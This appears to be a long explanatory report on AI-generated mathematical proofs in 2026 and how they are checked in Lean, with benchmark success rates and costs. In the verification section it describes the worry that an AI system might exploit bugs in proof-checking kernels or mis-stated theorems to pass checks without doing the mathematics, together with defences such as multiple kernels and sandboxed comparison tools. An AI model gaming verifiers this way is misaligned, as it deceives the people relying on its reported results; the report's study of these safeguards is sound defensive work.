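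where δ measures how far apart the points stay and *v* limits how skewed the lattice is. The exponent is the logarithm of the second quantity divided by the logarithm of the first. Since *f* cancels, the exponent is at least log(*uπR*²/4*v*δ²) / log(9*R*²/δ²), however many points there are. This is greater than 1 whenever *u* > 36*v*/π. What remains is to find fields of ever higher degree in which *v* stays bounded while the chosen prime keeps splitting completely, and a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies them.

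With 101 as the prime, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This refutes the conjecture, but the improvement is tiny. By a rough calculation, the new sets overtake Erdős's grid only when *n* is so large that its number of digits is itself a number with more than 10³⁶ digits. People soon improved the exponent. Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised it to about 1.014, and a later claim put it at 1.034, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026).

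The companion paper's contributors agree that the ingredients were known and that nobody had combined them for this problem. Sawin explains that keeping any single field fixed and letting the primes grow gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so there is no hint that fields of higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. Most other people had been trying to prove the conjecture because Erdős believed it.

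They differ on how much originality this leaves. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Yet he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He thought a proof would need a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. He guessed that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the construction, the first being to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood went further, saying she believes that if somebody had assembled a group with the same expertise as the nine and told them to look for a counterexample, they would have found it in about the time the nine spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to do that. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads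 OpenAI's mathematical work, conceded in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

Although OpenAI had asked these experts for their views, Wood complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, and Bloom thought that some geometers would be disappointed to get no new geometric tools. Mathematicians have since given better evidence of the result's value by using it. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues applied related techniques to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures for real numbers. It said that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products.

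### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of *n* numbers and returns *n* numbers, each computed from the inputs by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes there. If the determinant is not zero, any two different points close enough to that one have different outputs. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about maps whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture says that every such map can be reversed by another polynomial map, so no two inputs, however far apart, share an output.

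In one dimension this is easy, because the determinant is just the slope, and a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. In higher dimensions the conjecture remained open for decades, and the mathematician Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Alpöge's counterexample, from 19 July 2026, fits in a social media post. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

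- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check with fractions. At the second point, for example, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other half of the check is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Working it out takes nine derivatives and some algebra by hand, or a second on a computer.

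The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. For a map of this degree, some 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao made a similar count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, and concluded that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map.

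The map passed a check in Lean within hours. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in a different proof checker, Isabelle. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged turns it into a counterexample in every higher dimension. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives several new counterexamples. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

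Specialists readily believed the result, but at first they could not explain where it came from. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the map but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026).

Tao gave most of that account in a post two days after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots arises in three ways, since any of the roots can belong to the linear factor, which is why three points land in the same place. But a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor, and the multiplication is reversible over short distances. Restricting it to a suitable three-dimensional set gives a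 map with both of the required properties. Surprisingly, a polynomial change of coordinates turns this curved set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether a person could have found the map. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts with the expression *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one of the map's three outputs. This expression has *x* as a factor, and no output of a reversible polynomial map can factor in this way, so any map that includes it and has a constant determinant must be a counterexample. Van den Essen then makes the simplest choice at every step, using only undergraduate algebra. The search ends in a quadratic equation with a single solution, and the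 resulting map is Alpöge's up to a change of scale. However, he was working backwards from a known answer, and he admits that when he first considered an even simpler starting expression, he thought success was too much to hope for.

Kevin Buzzard welcomed the result but said in July that AI systems could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because they tended to fill gaps with plausible-sounding padding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made that judgement out of date within four months.

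### The ten results of August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, all from an early version of its model Astra. The company says nobody had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least ten years. The descriptions below simplify the list in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
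| Error-correcting codes | A much lower ceiling on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | Some groups cannot be approximated by shuffles of finite sets |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: an algebra built from certain groups does not always determine the group |
| Arithmetic circuits | Formulas for the permanent, a quantity computed from an *n* × *n* table of numbers, need size of order *n*⁴/log *n* or more |
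| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a lattice is hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A faster-than-exponential lower bound, which settles Erdős problem 183 |
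| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

Some of these results are complete answers and others are partial progress. Ehrhart's question is settled in every dimension. The sphere-packing result limits the density but does not identify the densest packing. The bound of order *n*⁴/log *n* for the permanent does not decide whether it needs formulas whose size grows faster than every polynomial. At least six of the ten results prove general statements, so Gowers's description of AI as mainly good at counterexamples was already too narrow ten weeks after he gave it.

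Employees prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The papers run to 249 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

Henry Yuen spent a couple of years as a student working on quantum parallel repetition, and in 2016 he proved that the chance of winning falls at least as fast as a power of the number of games. Whether it falls exponentially remained one of his favourite open problems. About a month before Astra's proof was announced, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that Astra's proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably know collectively. He could not yet see why anyone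 would have thought to try that approach.

It is less clear that these solutions required Astra. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within a day. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, which suggests that Claude was not simply repeating OpenAI's proofs. But Alpöge already knew that a machine could solve every problem on the list, which OpenAI did not know when it started.

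### Unique games and linear programming

A unique game is a kind of colouring puzzle. One has to colour the points of a network, and each link carries a rule under which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If it is possible to obey every rule, a solution is easy to find: choose a colour for one point and follow the links. In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules must fail. With enough colours, it should be NP-hard even to tell a network in which one can obey 99 per cent of the rules from one in which nobody can obey more than 1 per cent. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can quickly check.)

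Semidefinite programming is a standard technique for finding approximate answers to optimisation problems. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for a large family of these problems, finding even slightly better approximations than this technique gives is NP-hard (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

OpenAI's proof came out in the October release with a Lean certificate. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Her first impression was that OpenAI's proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that it mentioned earlier work without explaining it. She also said that its construction was completely new. Nobody made as strong a claim of originality for the unit distance proof, but she made hers within a day of publication, when apparently nobody had yet understood the argument.

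Human researchers were not far behind. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, which Minzer had worked on for seven years. On 11 September he heard a rumour that OpenAI had the full result. Three days later they posted a 95-page manuscript, with a note that it was not yet in the state they wanted, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) calls their result a milestone in its own right.

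On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under constraints when all the formulas are linear. An example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Efficient methods have existed for decades, but the number of arithmetic steps they need can grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints and grows at most polynomially with them. Whether such an algorithm exists was a question on Smale's 1998 list, as was the Jacobian conjecture.

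In the other result, OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints of a linear program enclose a many-sided body, and the best value lies at one of its corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed a limit on how many edges one must follow to get from any corner to any other. Francisco Santos refuted that limit in 2010, but the weaker polynomial conjecture, that the number of edges never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, remained open. Its disproof means that the simplex method, the classic algorithm that moves from corner to corner along the edges, cannot be fast on every problem, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge.

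By 1 December OpenAI had also proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Antipov (2026) points out in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the Millennium Prize problem in that subject still carries a million-dollar prize.

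## How is an AI proof checked, and what does the check leave open?

The evidence that most of the famous AI proofs of 2026 are correct is that somebody checked them in Lean. That check takes several programs and at least one careful human reader. On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard divides it into four questions. Does the formal statement match the theorem mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes all of it without errors? Does the code prove that statement rather than a different one? And is the proof valid?

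### The statement and its definitions

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, the symbol `:=` and a proof. In `theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`, the whole proof is `rfl`, which works because both sides compute to the same value. If `sorry` is written in place of a proof, Lean accepts the statement provisionally and gives a warning.

Somebody has to read the statement closely. The slip in Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier was fairly harmless, since it made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 101 and 103 do. Somebody might type it like this:

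```
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
    n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every *n* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, such that (*p* − *q*)² is at most 4. On paper this is correct, because two different primes above 2 meet the last condition only if they are exactly 2 apart. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which include no negatives, so Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would go below zero. It therefore computes 101 − 199 as 0, and 101 and 199 count as twin primes. The statement now requires only two different primes above *n*, and Euclid proved over two thousand years ago that there are always more primes. A Lean proof would take a few lines and every checker would accept it, but it would prove nothing about twin primes. Writing *p* + 2 = *q* instead avoids the problem.

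People also need to read the definitions behind a statement. Human experts have given Mathlib's definitions careful attention, but many famous problems involve concepts that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that needs over 10,000 lines of additional code. A more pressing case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. The definitions behind its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

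He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong, and nobody can prove a wrong list. That reasoning is fair for this theorem, where nearly every error would make the statement false, but it would not help with the twin primes case above.

### Axioms and kernels

Every Lean proof rests on axioms, and ordinary mathematics needs three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third allows Lean to treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as one object. A careless or dishonest user could declare the desired theorem as a fourth axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on,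 along with any leftover `sorry`.

Much of Lean consists of large programs that help users find proofs. Nobody has to trust these programs, because a small program called the kernel checks each step of their output against the rules of logic. An error in the kernel could let through a proof of a false statement, from which any other statement could then be proved, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such errors. He published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026.

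Some people have worried that an AI system might exploit a bug in a proof-checking kernel instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry theoretical because he has never seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still took the bugs seriously. The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels, such as nanoda and lean4lean, written by different people in different programming languages, because two of them are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Breitner added another kernel, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Faulty translation of con-leche into machine code could still introduce errors, so he also had AI produce a version called con-ron in another language and proved that it follows the same procedure.

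Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and a few weeks later people used con-leche to check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would be a concern if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda do not depend on it.

A valid proof may still prove something other than what it appears to. A file can give a familiar name a new meaning, so a theorem labelled `RiemannHypothesis` need not be about Mathlib's definition of that name. Compiling Lean code also means running it, and malicious code could in principle interfere with the check. Comparator, which Anthropic calls the standard validation tool, addresses both problems. It starts from two files:

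- The challenge contains the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. It imports only trusted material such as Mathlib, so a person can read it quickly.
- The solution contains the developer's proof.

Comparator confirms that the theorem in the solution is exactly the one in the challenge, checks the axioms and sends the proof to the kernels. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and the kernels receive the proof as exported plain data, which cannot run as code. Comparator does not detect errors in the challenge itself, so the twin prime example would pass.

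### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive on his website. There was no paper. The archive had 175,187 files and 17 million lines, nearly seven times as many lines as Mathlib. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) counts this as the second Millennium Prize problem solved with AI in about three months, after an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, in September.

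The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how much the number of primes up to *x* can differ from the expected number. A zero with real part β adds to that count a wave whose height grows roughly like *x*^β. Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The count would then never differ from the expected number by much more than √*x*.

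An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sets out the argument in three stages. The first takes weighted sums over primes and their powers, subtracts the expected values, and shows that a certain combination of these sums stays below *x*^(1/2 + 9ε) for all *x* in windows from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). Here ε can be arbitrarily small, and such windows occur for arbitrarily large *Y*. The second argues that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would produce an oscillation too large to stay below that bound in every window, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any nontrivial zero with real part less than 1/2 would have a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, so all nontrivial zeros must have real part 1/2.

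Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge traces this stage to Stepanov's method for proving an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points, but it was unclear what "many times over" could mean for whole numbers. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another.

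His timeline runs from the October release, on 6 October, to 16 November. The release included a 199-page proof that no zero has real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width.

Checking began within hours. The statement was the easy part, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal version 16 months earlier as part of their work on Mathlib. Nobody could have bent it to fit this proof. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The zeta function has no proper value at 1, but Lean insists on assigning one.)

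Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the programs and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He records that all the files had compiled by the afternoon of the release and that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. No checker rejected anything, but older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not read one kind of definition in the proof. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

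When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same export, and two separate tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. Lean's own kernel had accepted every file separately, but Maier reports that it was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November.

A shorter proof soon made that run much less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version with identical theorem statements and about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. There is also a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put the compact edition through Comparator, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. ("Generalized" refers to a family of related functions,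 the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which the proof also covers. Mathematicians often use the name for a broader claim, which remains unproved.)

Human readers have made slower progress. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He also wrote that Claude's prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which TechSpot and many others repeated. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose. The real length was about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. These gaps are only in the explanation, since the Lean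 proof is complete.

### A human draft on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the manuscript of a proposed proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which he described as "all human, with no AI" (ravivakil, 2026, *Hurried Announcement*). Brian Conrad of Stanford had been examining the proof for months, and the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the draft has 940 pages and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

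Nobody could yet explain the proof that computers could check. People could read the draft, but no computer had checked it, and Vakil hoped that others would quickly check and formalise it. Until somebody formalises it, specialists can verify it only by working through hundreds of pages.

Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. He thinks Conrad's objection dates from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. He was sceptical of Masullo's draft but acknowledged that he could be wrong. He also refused to take AI-generated lists of its errors at face value, since ChatGPT often makes easily fixed problems sound serious.

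Calegari is right about the theorem's truth, which does not depend on what Alpöge understands. Conrad's complaint is stronger as a point about what mathematicians owe one another. Alpöge has promised a proper write-up and talks.

### The error record of the October release

Dozens of volunteers were checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the 722 papers in the October release attracted far less attention. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof at publication. By 10 October, four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14. Those 17 make up about 2 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 5 per cent of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal in research mathematics. But four days is very little time to find mistakes in so many papers, so the true error rate may well be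 higher.

The latest figures, from Buzzard's post of 12 November, still show three withdrawn papers. All three traced back to the same sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), and none had a Lean proof. This fits the idea that formalisation catches mistakes, but a single error is weak evidence for it.

Buzzard also found that around 45 per cent of the papers had some Lean code, whereas the earlier figure of 42 per cent counted only complete proofs. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company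 went ahead with the release before some of the formalisations were finished.

For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four of his questions, though he had no reason to think that any would fail. A reader who sees "comes with Lean code" beside one of these results should still check whether anyone has compared the formal statement with the paper's.

The papers without Lean proofs need human referees, and their poor writing makes refereeing difficult. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "some tremendous ideas" in papers that are "atrociously written", and says that some are wrong. Volunteers have been rewriting the papers and adding missing citations since late October, in a project that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced in *oai-math-revised*.

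### From 18 pages to 1.2 million lines

Formalising every AI proof would seem the obvious way to check it, and the unit distance proof gives an idea of how long a formal version can be. The original proof is 18 pages long. On 26 June 2026, five weeks after it appeared, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete Lean version. It has 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 for each page of the original.

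The paper could simply cite class field theory, a large body of number theory from the early twentieth century. Mathlib did not contain the global part of the theory, so the formal version had to include the parts it relied on. In 2025 even people working on the subject thought this was hopelessly far off.

With AI, formal proofs take little human labour, but checking them takes a lot of computing. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his own machine ran out of memory. He could make no claims about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura knows of one project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of over a billion, which the current way of running independent kernels could not handle.

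Line counts exaggerate the difficulty, though. Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof shows that AI-written code can be over 200 times longer than it needs to be, and the unit distance formalisation may be similarly bloated. Bloat also makes the code hard to reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean specialists, supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

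### Outside the reach of a checker

Lean cannot detect a rediscovery. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, which everyone agrees was open, but it does matter for the October papers, which Calegari judges to violate the profession's expectations about crediting earlier work. A new result can also rely on existing methods. Leech and colleagues call the 7/8 theorem unprecedented in significance, but under originality they quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. They note that the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

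The check also doesn't show which results are important. Maier reports that the original Riemann archive contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The kernel checks them all the same way, so mathematicians have to find the few that contain the new ideas. That is why Calegari ended his post by saying that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

The code also doesn't show how much of the work the machine did. The claim that Claude had the decisive idea rests on Alpöge's account. In the same post, Calegari, writing as Persiflage, first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a library of every possible text and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that this gave Alpöge too little credit and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

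A Lean file does not contain the model's failed attempts, which readers would need to judge how typical a success is. OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, but it published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs.

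## How many problems do AI systems fail to solve for each one they solve?

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom take four shortcomings from the lecture:

- Developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems their systems tried.
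- They often do not disclose how many attempts a solution took or how much computing it used.
- The people running the systems are often good mathematicians, and without their prompts nobody can tell how far they steered the search.
- Some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

AI solutions overlap with the literature to varying degrees, from repeating a published proof to combining known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Adamczewski and Bloom also complain that developers do not run different models on the same problems, so nobody can say when models first became able to solve them.

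A few projects count their failures. Their success rates range from zero to 90 per cent, mostly because they chose different problems.

### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. Bloom chose its problems from the 652 open on his site, looking for the hardest and most interesting. He required that a solution to each, if a human produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026.

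The benchmark has 68 conjectures but only 65 problems, because two problems appear more than once. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is listed as a separate conjecture.

A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has to write a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and the proof counts if it passes Comparator. The model can run code and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access or human help.

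Epoch AI ran five models: a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. As of 1 September 2026, Astra had solved two of the conjectures and the other models had solved none, so 338 of the 340 attempts failed.

Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 in 15 hours, for $218. The problem concerns infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that in any piece with *n* points, one can delete a few links and then colour the points with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted links grows with *n*. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

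It proved the conjecture in problem 126 in 16 hours, at a cost of $247. The conjecture says that if you add every pair among *n* different whole numbers and multiply the sums together, the number of different primes dividing the product exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large enough.

Two out of 68 is 2.9 per cent, but with so few successes the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval has these limits:

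- The lower limit is the rate *p* at which two or more successes would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, so 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ − 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ = 0.025. This gives 0.4 per cent.
- The upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer successes would have a 2.5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ + 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ + 2278*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶⁶ = 0.025. This gives 10.2 per cent.

For a model that solved none of the 68, the interval runs from zero to 5.3 per cent. The intervals overlap, so a single run is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four.

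Repeated attempts give stronger evidence. Epoch AI later ran Astra on the same problems less systematically, with larger budgets and varied settings, and Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
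| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, and never solved any of the other three for under $300. A second run of the benchmark would therefore probably produce the same two solutions. The confidence interval mainly describes the uncertainty about how Astra would do on other problems of the same standard, and only loosely, because Bloom did not choose his list at random.

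Problem 1 is the most notable of the five. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, so no set could be much more compact than the powers of two. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

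Epoch AI also completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded. Adding the five solved problems gives 14 successes in 192 attempts, a success rate of about 7 per cent. If every attempt had had that chance, Astra would have solved about 13 different problems. It solved five, including one in all six attempts. Evidently only a few of the problems are well within its reach, so running it again helps less than the average success rate suggests.

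### The cost of a solution

The two solutions in the benchmark run cost $233 on average. Including the 66 failures at $300 each raises the cost to about $10,000 per solution. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, Astra's five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or at least $44,000 each. Some of that money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again.

The first of these totals is too low. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured the cost of each attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding Astra's disproof of problem 1, which cost $405 in the same run. But their figure of roughly $20,000 for the run seems to count every failure at $300. At the true prices, the run must have cost about $37,000.

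Astra had a tool that reported its remaining budget, but the tool showed about $140 still available when Astra had already spent $300. The correction could not undo any effect this error had on how Astra paced its work.

Adamczewski and Bloom call $10,000 a modest cost for solving an important open problem, and it is probably less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. But it is more than 40 times the cost when only successful attempts are counted, which is how developers have usually presented their costs.

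### Wider searches

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched through the 700 Erdős problems listed as open, with far less selection. The success rate of their Gemini-based system depends on which stage of the sifting one counts.

| Counted as a success | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 technically correct answers | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| 13 correct answers to the intended question | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
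| 13 correct answers to the intended question | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| 5 answers with no earlier solution found | 700 problems | 0.7% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first figure, but only the last one shows how often the system settled a problem that nobody had settled before. If the team had stopped before searching the literature, the rate of new solutions would have looked more than twice as high.

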